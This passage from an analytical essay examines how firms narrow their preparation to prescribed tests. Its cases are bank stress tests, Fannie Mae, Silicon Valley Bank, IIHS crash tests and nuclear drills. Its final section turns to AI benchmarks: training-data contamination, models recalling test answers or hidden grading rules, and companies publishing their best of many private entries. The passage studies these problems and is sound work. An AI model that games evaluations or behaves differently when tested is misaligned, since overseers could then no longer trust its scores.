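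The new models were no worse at predicting ordinary losses. Niepmann and Stebunovs fed actual economic conditions from 2013 to 2016 into both the 2014 and 2016 models and compared the results with the banks' reported loan loss reserves. The 2014 models explained 48 percent of the variation and the 2016 models 50 percent. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model that works well in ordinary years can still underestimate losses in the severe conditions that stress tests simulate.

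Philippon and colleagues (2017), whose method Niepmann and Stebunovs borrowed, studied the EU tests of 2011 and 2014, but not 2016. They found no bias by bank size or ownership in either the scenarios or the losses. This is compatible with Niepmann and Stebunovs's result. If every bank fits its model to the scenario to a similar degree, no group of banks gains on another, and only a comparison across years will reveal the fitting.

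Outside stress tests, researchers can check banks' models against actual loan defaults. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite Behn and colleagues (2016), who studied German banks after regulators let them set capital requirements with their own models. Loans made under the new system carried lower risk weights than other loans but defaulted more often. This is firmer evidence than swapping one estimated model for another, because it rests on actual losses. The study concerns everyday capital rules, but banks have the same incentive to understate risk when they model their own stress tests.

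American banks can't tailor the Federal Reserve's models, but they can learn to predict their results. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), as described by Niepmann and Stebunovs, found that projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 US tests were almost perfectly correlated for banks that took both. Gallardo and colleagues (2016) found that as results became more stable, more sophisticated banks managed their spare capital more aggressively. That fits Barr's prediction that banks will shrink their management buffers when the test is more predictable. It also means that banks began doing this years before the Federal Reserve agreed to publish its models.

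### Whether close scrutiny restrains banks

An ECB article (2019) argued that the EU test may be prone to gaming because banks run their own models and want to appear resilient. Supervisors challenge the banks' figures in three rounds of about a month each, comparing every submission with those of similar banks and with results from the supervisors' own models. A bank whose figures look too favourable must revise or justify them.

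In *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test*, Kok, Müller and colleagues (2021) studied how these challenges affect banks. They measured scrutiny by the number and type of questions supervisors raised, and linked closer scrutiny to lower risk-taking. According to Barbieri and colleagues, this effect was separate from the effect of capital requirements and appeared strongest at banks with robust risk management.

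If this is right, part of a test's usefulness has little to do with the scenario. A supervisor who keeps asking why a loss estimate is so low may make a bank more careful about all its lending, and careful lending also helps in disasters the scenario doesn't cover. But supervisors ask more questions of banks whose submissions look odd, and those banks may have been about to reduce their risks anyway.

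Barbieri and colleagues point out that window dressing makes this kind of study harder. If a bank cuts its risk-weighted assets from 100 to 95 for 31 December and returns to 100 by June, a researcher who starts measuring in December will conclude that the bank took more risk after the test, while one who starts in September will find no change. In their data, most of the reduction in risk came before the test and little after it, so discipline by supervisors can explain less of the reduction in 2021 and 2023.

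Barbieri and colleagues also looked at what happened after the results came out. The authority published individual results for some banks, while the ECB released only totals for the rest. Among poor scorers, the banks with published results saw their CET1 ratios fall by 0.55 percent for each extra point of capital they had lost in the scenario. The researchers see this as a sign of market discipline, but that reading is odd because public embarrassment should lead a weak bank to raise its capital ratio. Banks undoing their window dressing could produce the same fall.

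### How tested banks came to resemble one another

In *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Bank Lending* (2020), Bräuning and Fillat of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston looked for portfolio convergence among 19 large US banks from late 2011 to the end of 2016. Their data covered nearly all the banks' business loans of at least $1 million.

They measured similarity by comparing the shares of each bank's portfolio in each category. A bank with 60 percent of its loans in manufacturing and 40 percent in property would score as similar to a bank with 50 percent in each. Across broad classes of assets, the similarity of the tested banks rose by more than 5 percent, while that of large untested banks hardly changed. The tested banks' business loans became about 10 percent more similar by credit rating and by region, and about 5 percent more similar by industry.

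Each tested bank became more diversified, but the tested banks as a group became more concentrated. A hypothetical example with three equal-sized banks shows how both can happen. At first, one lends only to manufacturers, one only to property companies and one only to shops. Then each moves to 50 percent manufacturing, 25 percent property and 25 percent shops. Economists often measure concentration by squaring the shares and adding them up. By that measure, each bank's concentration falls from 1 to 0.375. The three banks combined started with a third of their lending in each industry, so their concentration rises from 0.333 to 0.375. A slump in manufacturing that would once have ruined one bank and left the other two unharmed would now hurt all three.

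Banks that did poorly on the tests tended to have unusual portfolios, which afterwards became more like those of banks that had done well. Some of this would probably have happened without a test, because an unusual bank has more room to become typical than to become more unusual. Lending records provide better evidence. Bräuning and Fillat compared loans from different banks to the same borrower, so a fall in the borrower's demand for credit could not explain the result. Banks with poor results cut back on the kinds of loans that did badly in the scenario, but did not lend more of the kinds that did well. Investment grew 14 percentage points less at firms that borrowed only from these banks than at comparable firms that borrowed from none of them.

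Other rules also changed between 2011 and 2016, and the untested banks were smaller. In the published version, *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity*, Bräuning and Fillat (2025) rule out one other explanation for the shift, ordinary capital requirements, because they find the same shift among assets that count equally towards those requirements.

In Europe, by contrast, Barbieri and colleagues found that the portfolios of tested banks became about 1 percent less similar before the test and about 2 percent less similar during and after it. The banks that scored worst diverged the most. This held for several ways of classifying assets, but not all. Results for loan portfolios around the 2023 test were mixed, with some temporary increases in similarity.

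The difference may come from who runs the models. If the Federal Reserve's model projects high losses on a certain type of loan, it does so for every bank. European banks use their own models, so each may find a different way to improve its result. Barbieri and colleagues suggest that this could offset the tendency of a common scenario to push banks toward the same assets. If they are right, an authority has to choose between letting firms use their own models, which they can tailor to improve their results, and imposing a common model, which gives them a reason to hold the same assets.

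Two studies are not enough to settle this. Bräuning and Fillat covered the first five years of regular testing in the United States, while Barbieri and colleagues looked at roughly a year around each of two later tests. European banks had been through several tests by then and may already have converged as much as they were going to. Both effects are also small. A change in similarity of 2 or 5 percent matters a great deal if it involves the assets that fail in the next crisis, and very little otherwise.

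### Risks outside the scenario

These studies show that banks react to being tested. The further claim that they neglect disasters missing from the scenario rests mostly on inference.

Bräuning and Fillat come closest to taking that step. In *How Regulatory Stress Tests Affect Bank Lending* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), they warn that banks' adjustments may have led to a build-up of shared risks that the single US scenario does not capture. They were more cautious in a footnote to the 2020 paper, writing that more analysis was needed to tell whether banks were taking on more of these risks or simply lending to safer borrowers. In the 2025 version, they report that the banks' contributions to systemic risk increased. That finding makes the worry more serious, but it doesn't show that the banks had become less prepared for any particular disaster.

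One difficulty is that nobody has a list of the disasters that stress tests leave out. A researcher can invent fifty and estimate each bank's losses in all of them, but her result will depend on which fifty she picks. If tested banks have become more exposed to twenty and less exposed to thirty, it isn't obvious whether their preparation has narrowed.

Supervisors sort loans by rating, industry, region and maturity because they expect those features to matter, so the records may not show other risks that borrowers share. A bank whose borrowers are in different industries but all ship their goods through the same port would look well diversified by industry. Some preparation also doesn't appear on the balance sheet. Barr expects banks to put less effort into finding risks for themselves, but no register records how risk departments spend their time.

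Higher capital can offset a portfolio's greater exposure to shocks that the tests leave out. Suppose a bank with capital of 8 would lose 6 in a recession and 6 in a shock that no scenario includes. After a few years of tests, it has capital of 12 and would lose 4 in the recession and 9 in the other shock. The portfolio is now more exposed to the other shock, but the bank would survive it with 3 left instead of 2. Bräuning and Fillat note that banks' capital buffers had risen to levels not seen for many years. A study would have to examine both assets and capital to detect both the portfolio's greater exposure and the capital that offsets it.

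Niepmann and Stebunovs found far larger losses when they applied the 2016 models to the 2014 scenario, which gives some indication of how results change when banks face a scenario they did not prepare for. But the comparison measures the losses banks reported, and the choice of model did not change their loans or what they would have lost in a real recession.

A better study would compare banks' balance sheets from before regular testing began with those from some years later. It would run both sets through the prescribed scenario and several others that the banks had never seen, using a single independent model that no bank could tailor. If testing narrows what banks prepare for, losses should fall in the prescribed scenario and fall less, or even rise, in the others. The Lloyd's comparison of old and new cyber scenarios is similar, except that the syndicates make the estimates themselves.

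## Case histories in which the event differed from the prescribed test

When a real disaster follows a test, the two can be compared. A firm may pass a test and still fail because the scenario was too mild or of the wrong kind, or because the model misestimated the losses from a reasonable scenario. The test may also have left out the firm, or the part of its business that failed. None of these faults proves that narrowing occurred, because a firm can pass a bad test and collapse without having changed its preparations to suit the test.

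### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy American mortgages or guarantee them against default, and by mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion worth. From 2002 their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), used a stress test to set their capital requirement and published every scenario, equation and parameter. By their reported figures, both companies exceeded the requirement in all 24 quarters it was in force. On 6 September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

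The test covered ten years of stress in housing and interest rates. Congress had told OFHEO to relate the credit losses to the worst that any sizeable region had suffered. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and had the scenario's house prices follow the path that prices took in that part of the country over the next decade. Prices in the scenario fell 11 percent from peak to trough, while the actual fall after 2006 was 18 percent. The scenario also had prices rising slightly for the first ten quarters, although mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years.

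The scenario was too mild, but the model was also badly wrong. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) ran the published model on the actual path of house prices and interest rates, so that a mild scenario could not explain its errors. The model still predicted that about 0.5 percent of loans would default within two years, when the true figure was 2.0 percent at the end of 2007 and 2.5 percent in 2008. OFHEO had estimated the model on mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. In data from before 2000, borrowers who put down less than 10 percent of the price were about four times as likely to default as those who put down more than 40 percent, but by the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely.

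The researchers then reran the test with better models and the actual fall in prices. The law required capital of at least 0.45 percent against guaranteed mortgages, so estimated losses above that level would have been a warning.

| Model | Losses pass 0.45% in the published scenario | Losses pass 0.45% with the real fall in prices | Estimated losses at the takeover, published scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
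| As published | Q3 2008 | Q4 2007 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Q4 2007 | Around the start of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with more variables | Q2 2007 | By Q3 2006 | 3.7% |

The published test produced a warning in the quarter when the companies failed. Re-estimating the model would have produced the warning nine months earlier, and a better model with a harsher scenario would have produced it two years earlier. These estimates cover only 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business.

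Even the best version of the test showed no problem before 2006. Taken literally, its results implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital. Frame and colleagues find this implausible and attribute it to the test counting only the mortgages that the companies already had. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them.

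There is little sign that these two companies prepared for the test, although the case is often told as a warning about firms that do. The test rarely affected how much capital they had to hold. Freddie Mac's requirement under the test stayed below 2 percent of assets from 2003 to 2007, while a simpler legal minimum already made it hold between 3 and 4.5 percent, so it had nothing to gain from a better test result. Frame and colleagues suspect that publishing the model let the companies take risks that it missed, and the companies did buy more loans to borrowers who had given little proof of income, a factor the model ignored. But adding proof of income and credit scores to the model hardly improved its forecasts. Local house prices and unemployment accounted for most of the gain in accuracy.

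Publication did more harm by making the test hard to change. The law required OFHEO to describe the test in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it, and to seek public comment on changes. OFHEO also depended on Congress for its annual budget, and the companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. Frame and colleagues think this combination kept the model from changing. The case supports Barr's worry that the Federal Reserve's published models will become outdated, although the Federal Reserve funds itself and is much harder to intimidate.

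### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. After it disclosed losses on the bonds, depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve's recession scenarios at the time assumed that interest rates would fall or stay low, so the bank may appear to have prepared for the wrong shock.

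Silicon Valley Bank had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. After the 2008 crisis the Federal Reserve introduced stricter standards, including stress tests, for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. A 2018 law raised the threshold. Silicon Valley Bank passed $100 billion, the new starting level for the tests, only in 2021, and its first test was not due until 2024. Signature Bank failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* explains that most of the stricter standards did not apply to Signature because it had no holding company. Neither failure can therefore show that the Federal Reserve's scenarios narrowed a bank's preparation.

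The scenario probably would not have revealed the danger anyway. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital and $100 billion of bonds that lose 6 percent of their value for every percentage point that interest rates rise. If rates rise two points, the bank loses $12 billion, which is more than its capital. In a scenario where rates fall two points, the same bonds gain $12 billion, so the bank's most dangerous holding appears to protect it.

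Having the test assume rising instead of falling interest rates would not have been enough. Accounting rules let banks leave many losses on bonds out of their capital until they sell them, and higher rates usually increase what a bank earns on its loans. The test also follows capital over nine quarters, whereas the run on Silicon Valley Bank took two days. A useful test would have had to count the losses left out of capital and model what would happen if depositors noticed them.

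Barr listed the use of several stress scenarios among the coming changes in the letter introducing the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, according to Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve and FDIC reports*. In 2024 the Federal Reserve added exploratory scenarios, some of which included rising interest rates. It runs these to learn about weaknesses and does not attach a capital requirement to them.

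### The untested side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, crashes new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which the outer 25 percent of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. The test resembles the corner of a car hitting a tree, and the impact misses most of the structure that would normally absorb it. IIHS ran the test on the driver's side because every car on the road has a driver and many have no front passenger.

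At first, only about 10 percent of vehicles earned a good rating. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three quarters of those models then earned a good rating. IIHS took seven small SUVs with good ratings for the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that one performed at the level of a good rating, three were acceptable, two were marginal and one was poor.

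The Toyota RAV4 did worst. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the passenger's side than into the driver's side, and the door opened. The difference in the Nissan Rogue was 10 inches, and the pillar that held its door hinges tore off. Both cars were visibly built differently on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked the same on both sides but also did much worse on the passenger's side. IIHS thought their makers had probably used thicker or stronger metal only on the driver's side.

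Other factors explain some of the gap, but they fall far short of explaining 13 inches. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side, and results vary a little from one crash to the next. IIHS had picked cars that had done well on the driver's side, so a slightly worse result on the other side would be normal.

A second test makes the cause clearer. IIHS also crashed the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V on the passenger's side in its older moderate overlap test, where the barrier covers 40 percent of the front, and both would have earned good ratings. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car, so a manufacturer that sells worldwide has to protect both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and nobody had been running it on the passenger's side, where the RAV4 did poorly in it.

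IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly, but some were slow to improve the passenger's side. Ford strengthened the driver's side of the Escape for the 2017 model year and left the passenger's side unchanged. In 2018 the car rated poor, with the worst structural damage in its group, according to The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018).

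IIHS added the passenger's side to its ratings in 2017 because manufacturers had not always made the same improvements on both sides (IIHS, 2025). Ten of the first 13 midsize cars it tested earned a good rating. By 2023, nearly every new vehicle earned a good rating on both sides.

This is the clearest case of preparation following a test, because each car serves as its own comparison. It is less certain that this was narrowing in the strict sense, because IIHS did not crash the passenger's side of the older models, so nobody knows whether that side became weaker or stayed the same. If it stayed the same, the manufacturers were like the firm in the six-hazard example that kept its old effort and put all its new effort into the named hazards. In that case, passengers lost nothing, but they missed an improvement that was cheap enough for manufacturers to provide once IIHS examined that side.

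The same thing happened with the back seat, over a much longer period. The original moderate overlap test, from 1995, had a dummy only in the driver's seat. In 2022 IIHS added one behind the driver. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) reports that all 15 small SUVs in the first round had good ratings in the old test, but only two earned one in the new test. Manufacturers had added airbags and better seat belts in the front but often not in the rear. The back seat had once been safer than the front, but in vehicles from model year 2007 onwards, people wearing belts in the back were 46 percent more likely to suffer a fatal injury than those in the front. Jessica Jermakian of IIHS told Michigan Public (2026) that the rear seat "hadn't kept pace". The relative risk could have changed without the back seat becoming more dangerous, because the front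 became much safer.

Drivers gained a great deal in the meantime. IIHS (2026) estimates that improvements in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. IIHS assumed that the share of good-rated vehicles would never have risen without the tests. Manufacturers would surely have made some of the improvements anyway, so the estimate is probably too high. Even a fraction of it would be a large benefit, although protection on the passenger's side and in the back seat lagged.

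### Nuclear exercises that always ended the same way

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires each American nuclear plant to hold an evaluated emergency exercise every two years. NRC staff watch the plant's response, and FEMA assesses the state and local agencies. The plants write the scenarios with the state and local agencies.

To show that they could carry out every part of the emergency plan, the participants needed an accident that called for all of it. When NRC (2011) changed its rules, it listed four features that appeared in almost every exercise:

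- The plant's staff could not bring the accident under control before radioactive material escaped.
- The material escaped only after the plant had declared a general emergency, the highest of four levels.
- The release stopped before the exercise ended.
- The emergency moved up through the levels in order.

The NRC considered the timing improbable and worried that participants were learning to expect an unlikely kind of accident. A year later, NRC (2012) described plant staff and local officials who had become so used to scenarios requiring evacuation that they decided to evacuate long before the information supported it. In a real emergency, an unnecessary evacuation could cause deaths on the roads.

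Deciding early made sense in the exercises, because if every exercise ends with a large release, an official who orders an evacuation at the first sign of trouble is always right. The NRC called this "negative training". It is worse than neglecting small releases, because practising for a large release could make people respond worse to a small one. In the six-hazard example, effort spent on one hazard never increased the loss from another.

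The new rule required more varied scenarios, including some in which the plant is damaged but releases no radioactive material. It also added attacks on the plant, which the NRC had been reviewing since September 2001. An attack disrupts the usual plan because staff may have to shelter from gunfire instead of gathering at their normal posts, and the police may have to fight the attackers while directing an evacuation. The NRC considered leaving these changes to the plants but decided that voluntary programmes could not guarantee that every site would adopt and maintain them.

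The scenario was at fault in this case, even though no authority had written it. The plants had chosen the same script because it was the easiest way to show evaluators everything they wanted to see. An authority that wants to prevent narrowing can't rely on letting firms choose their own scenarios, because they may all choose the same one if it scores them on a single checklist.

No American plant has had a large release since these exercises became routine, so their effect on a real one is unknown. There is some evidence from smaller events. Between 2000 and 2009 the NRC found 13 real events in which a plant declared an emergency late or not at all, while plants kept reporting high scores for the same task in drills. All 13 were at the two lowest emergency levels, and none required measures to protect the public. The NRC suggested that the lack of a firm time limit might explain the delays.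 Another likely reason is that people in a drill know an emergency is coming.

### Fifteen national disasters

After September 2001, the US government also wrote a list of disasters for federal, state and city agencies. The Homeland Security Council, which advised the president, led the work on these fifteen National Planning Scenarios. Most were terrorist attacks with chemical, biological, nuclear or other weapons. The list also included a hurricane, an earthquake and pandemic influenza. The official introduction, which OODA Loop republished, described the scenarios as the foundation for national standards of preparedness.

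*HSPD-8* (2005), a government presentation, shows how planners used the scenarios to list the tasks that a major disaster might require, such as treating mass casualties. They then derived the capabilities that each level of government should build and maintain to perform those tasks. The government therefore meant the fifteen events to be a sample for working out general needs, not the only events agencies should prepare for.

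Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed the response in August 2005 even though a major hurricane was one of the fifteen scenarios on the list. Agencies had had little time to act on the list by then. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 resembled none of the scenarios.

In March 2011 President Obama replaced the policy with Presidential Policy Directive 8. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System*, the directive kept planning around capabilities but focused less on the scenarios. A law passed after Katrina required the country to prepare for all hazards, and general capabilities should in theory suit disasters that nobody has foreseen. The report also cites Paul Davis of the research institute RAND, who warned that military planners can develop a "fixation on particular enemies, particular wars" at the expense of more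 flexible plans.

The Congressional Research Service described the change as an evolution of the earlier policy, not a rejection of it, and FEMA's definition of capability-based planning still starts from a wide range of scenarios. *Two Steps Backward* (Mayer and McNeill, 2011), a critique from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, also approved of planning around capabilities but objected that the directive dismissed plans that agencies had spent seven years developing. The case therefore shows that officials came to think fifteen scenarios had too much influence on planning, but it is not evidence that agencies had become worse prepared for other disasters.

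### Practice that carried over

Rehearsing for one event can also help in another. After terrorists exploded a truck bomb under the World Trade Center in 1993, Rick Rescorla, head of security for the bank Morgan Stanley, made its staff practise leaving the building. In September 2001 the attackers used aircraft, but the staircases and the routine were the same, and nearly all of the roughly 2,700 Morgan Stanley employees in the south tower escaped. They had practised getting everyone down the stairs quickly, which works for a bomb, a fire or an aircraft.

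The number of people the drills saved is harder to estimate. Morgan Stanley's offices were below the floors that the aircraft hit, and nearly everyone below those floors survived, including people whose employers had held few drills. The case shows that practice for one event can help in a different one, but it provides little evidence about scenarios that an authority sets, because the drills were the bank's own idea.

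The crash tests seem to offer better evidence, with far more data. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compared vehicles in real accidents from 2012 to 2020. Drivers of vehicles rated good on the driver's side were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash of any kind than drivers of vehicles rated poor. That might mean a stronger structure helps in crashes unlike the test.

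But accident records don't identify small overlap crashes, so the 12 percent is for all frontal crashes. IIHS had found earlier that small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good moderate overlap ratings. If they caused the same share of the deaths in this study, a 48 percent reduction in small overlap deaths would account for the whole 12 percent, with no reduction in other frontal crashes. That would be a large effect, but smaller than the one found for the original side test. Drivers of cars rated good in that test are 70 percent less likely to die in a left-side crash.

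### What selected cases cannot prove

People remember Fannie Mae and Silicon Valley Bank because they failed. Researchers seldom study companies that passed a test and then survived a different disaster. Suppose that 100 tested firms and 100 similar untested firms face a disaster that no scenario included, and that 10 of the tested firms and 20 of the untested firms fail. Someone who collects only the failures among tested firms will have ten cases that seem to show that tests are dangerous, even though testing halved the number of failures.

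The differences between the events and their tests are also unsurprising. Every real disaster differs from every scenario in some detail, and anyone who knows the outcome can find the detail that mattered. Before 2006, OFHEO could have chosen among hundreds of harsher scenarios, and most of them would have made mortgages more expensive to guard against something that never happened. Frame and colleagues similarly argue that a test is not flawed merely because its scenario was milder than the eventual crash.

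The crash tests avoid some of these problems because IIHS picked the seven SUVs for their good ratings, before anyone knew how the passenger's side would perform. But a car manufacturer can see exactly which side faces the barrier, and strengthening one side does little for the other. A firm's preparation for a cyber attack or a recession may carry over much more to a different event, but none of these cases measures how much.

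## How AI developers and models respond to tests they know

An AI company that knows a test in advance can train its model for it, and the model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would at work. Carmakers can likewise prepare for a known crash test, but the car behaves the same way whether it hits a test barrier or a tree.

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that developers use to score and compare models. A benchmark resembles a prescribed scenario that a company can run privately as often as it likes before announcing a result.

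### Test answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard programming benchmark, consists of 500 real faults in public software. A model reads a description of each fault and writes a repair, which hidden tests check. The descriptions and original repairs are on the open web, where companies gather training data. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI prompted models from three developers to recall the benchmark, and that for some tasks all of them could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the task. One of OpenAI's models had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description did not specify, and the model had learned of it from the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting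 the score in February 2026.

Any of this can happen without a company intending it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" for a benchmark's own questions entering the training data, and "benchmaxxing" for practice on similar tasks. Leaked answers have the same effect as gaming, while practice is closer to narrowing, since the model does get better at that kind of task.

Researchers look for both by comparing scores on familiar tasks with scores on new or altered ones. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) collected new software faults and ran the same programming agents on these and on older ones. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, compares SWE-bench Verified with a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran an experiment by Lo and Lo, who had made small changes to 89 tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE, such as requiring lowercase filenames.

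| Test taker | Familiar tasks | New or altered tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent in 2025, old and fresh faults | 43.2% | 19.3% | 24.0 |
| Claude Fable 5, SWE-bench Verified and Pro | 95.0% | 80.0% | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSWE and altered tasks | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSWE and altered tasks | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 |

New tasks may be harder, which probably explains much of the drop in the first two rows. The 2025 agent solved 23 percent of the new faults in software projects that the old benchmark had also used, and 19 percent of those in other projects. Familiarity with the projects therefore accounts for about 4 points of the 24-point drop. Memorised repairs and harder tasks account for the rest, but how much each contributes is unknown.

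The altered DeepSWE tasks are better evidence because so little about them changed. DeepSWE was a response to leaked answers. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that its makers distrusted benchmarks built from public code because models had already seen the solutions. By November, two leading models did markedly worse on DeepSWE's tasks when someone changed the details, which suggests that replacing the questions helps only for a while.

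Preparation of this kind can even make a model worse at a close variant. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Schaeffer and Räuker studied a benchmark with hidden grading rules. Kimi K3.1 stated such rules as if they were part of its instructions in 23 percent of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of the rules, the model kept following the original rule. The nuclear plant staff who ordered evacuations too early in exercises made a similar mistake.

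### Whether the rankings survive

If every company's model was trained on the answers, all the scores rise together and the ranking may stay the same. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested this by comparing models' answers to published questions with their answers to paraphrases. A model with the necessary skill should do about equally well on both, while a model that has memorised the question should do better on the published wording.

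They first checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. Those models scored about 19 points higher on the published wording than on paraphrases, after adjusting for the paraphrases being harder for all models. On a mathematics benchmark, one of them fell 17 places when ranked only on the paraphrases. But none of 47 publicly released models moved more than three places. *GIM* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.97 between scores on the public and private parts of another benchmark, across 47 model configurations. That benchmark was new, so developers probably had little time to train on the public part.

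Xiao and Cheng's models date from the period of Llama 2 and 3, well before the current generation. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined four more recent base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. After a few sample questions, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96 percent of the problems in a programming benchmark, with their original solutions. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four to last. DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points.

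That penalty is harsh because it marks a leaked question wrong even if the model could have solved it unaided. ERNIE's score on the programming benchmark fell from 100 to under 4, which surely understates its ability, and its true average must lie between the two figures. Even so, DeepSeek's small loss shows that some developers' models have seen far more of the test than others, so the ranking can't be trusted.

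If companies all prepare equally for a test based on an incident scenario, their scores will be inflated but their ranking will stay the same. A regulator could still use the ranking to identify the best-prepared company. But the ranking would not be enough to judge whether any of them could cope with the incident, and the inflated scores would mislead the regulator about all of them.

A company can also choose which tests to report. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's nine benchmarks, two of which used questions that were not public, it was about eight months behind. CAISI committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the unflattering ones afterwards, though an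 American agency has its own interest in the comparison.

Some benchmarks now keep part of their questions private for later checks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) holds back 858 of its 1,865 problems, from software projects that don't appear in the public part, to find out whether models become overfitted. But a private test set removes only one cause of inflated scores, as *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out.

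### Entering many times and keeping the best

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, has no fixed questions to leak. Anyone can type in a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the ranking from January 2024 to April 2025, using records of about 2 million of these comparisons.

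They found that a few companies could enter many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Each score contains some luck, because it rests on a limited number of votes, and the best of several scores is luckier than average. In symbols, if a company enters *N* versions with estimated scores *s*₁ to *s*_N, all with the same true skill, then for *N* of at least 2

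E[max(*s*₁, …, *s*_N)] > E[*s*₁].

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising. But a company could have published the higher score and withdrawn the lower. If those margins are the usual 95 percent intervals, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 20 points too high on average.

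The 27 versions presumably differed, so picking the best one is partly good product development. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and some of that gap may reflect quality. It is unfair, though, to hide the other attempts and rank the winner against companies that entered only once. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models competed in the same ranking, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the Arena.

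Another experiment by Singh and colleagues comes close to measuring narrowing. They trained models on a fixed budget and raised the share of Arena conversations in the training data from zero to 70 percent. The models' win rate against the same opponent rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on a benchmark closely tied to the Arena, but the extra Arena data brought only limited benefits on other tasks. This result resembles that of the concentrated firm in the six-hazard example, except that they did not report large losses elsewhere.

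### One pass and its close variants

Even a model that has never seen a question can pass it once and fail it the next time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) studied this in *Humanity's First Exam* with easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They ran 18 models on 544 prompts, arranged in families of four close variants.

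The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 percent when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeats and close variants. Each of the five could get at least one right answer in every family of variants, so they did not lack the ability. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

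A few errors can greatly reduce the number of families a model answers perfectly if they are spread across many families. Suppose a model gets 19 of the 544 prompts wrong, an accuracy of 96.5 percent. If the errors fall in only five of the 136 families, the model answers the other 131, or 96 percent, perfectly. If each error falls in a different family, it answers only 117, or 86 percent, perfectly. The measured results look much more like the second case, in which a right answer to one variant is hardly any evidence about the other three.

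These failure rates are not typical of easy questions, because every family began with a prompt that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so a text-only scenario might give steadier results.

The same reasoning applies to a safety test. Imagine that a regulator checks whether a hospital's AI agent will refuse a forged instruction to delete patient records. If the agent fails a share *f* of the possible versions of the forgery, its chance of passing *n* randomly chosen versions in a row is

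(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

An agent that fails one version in ten has a 90 percent chance of passing a single prescribed version. It has a 35 percent chance of passing all of ten versions, and it takes 29 to bring that chance below 5 percent. A company can easily run 29 versions on a model but could hardly hold 29 crisis exercises with its staff. The calculation works only if the regulator draws the versions at random and the company hasn't trained on them. Google published about a fifth of its prompts and withheld the rest. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google is also offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find new tasks that leading models fail.

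### When the model recognises the test

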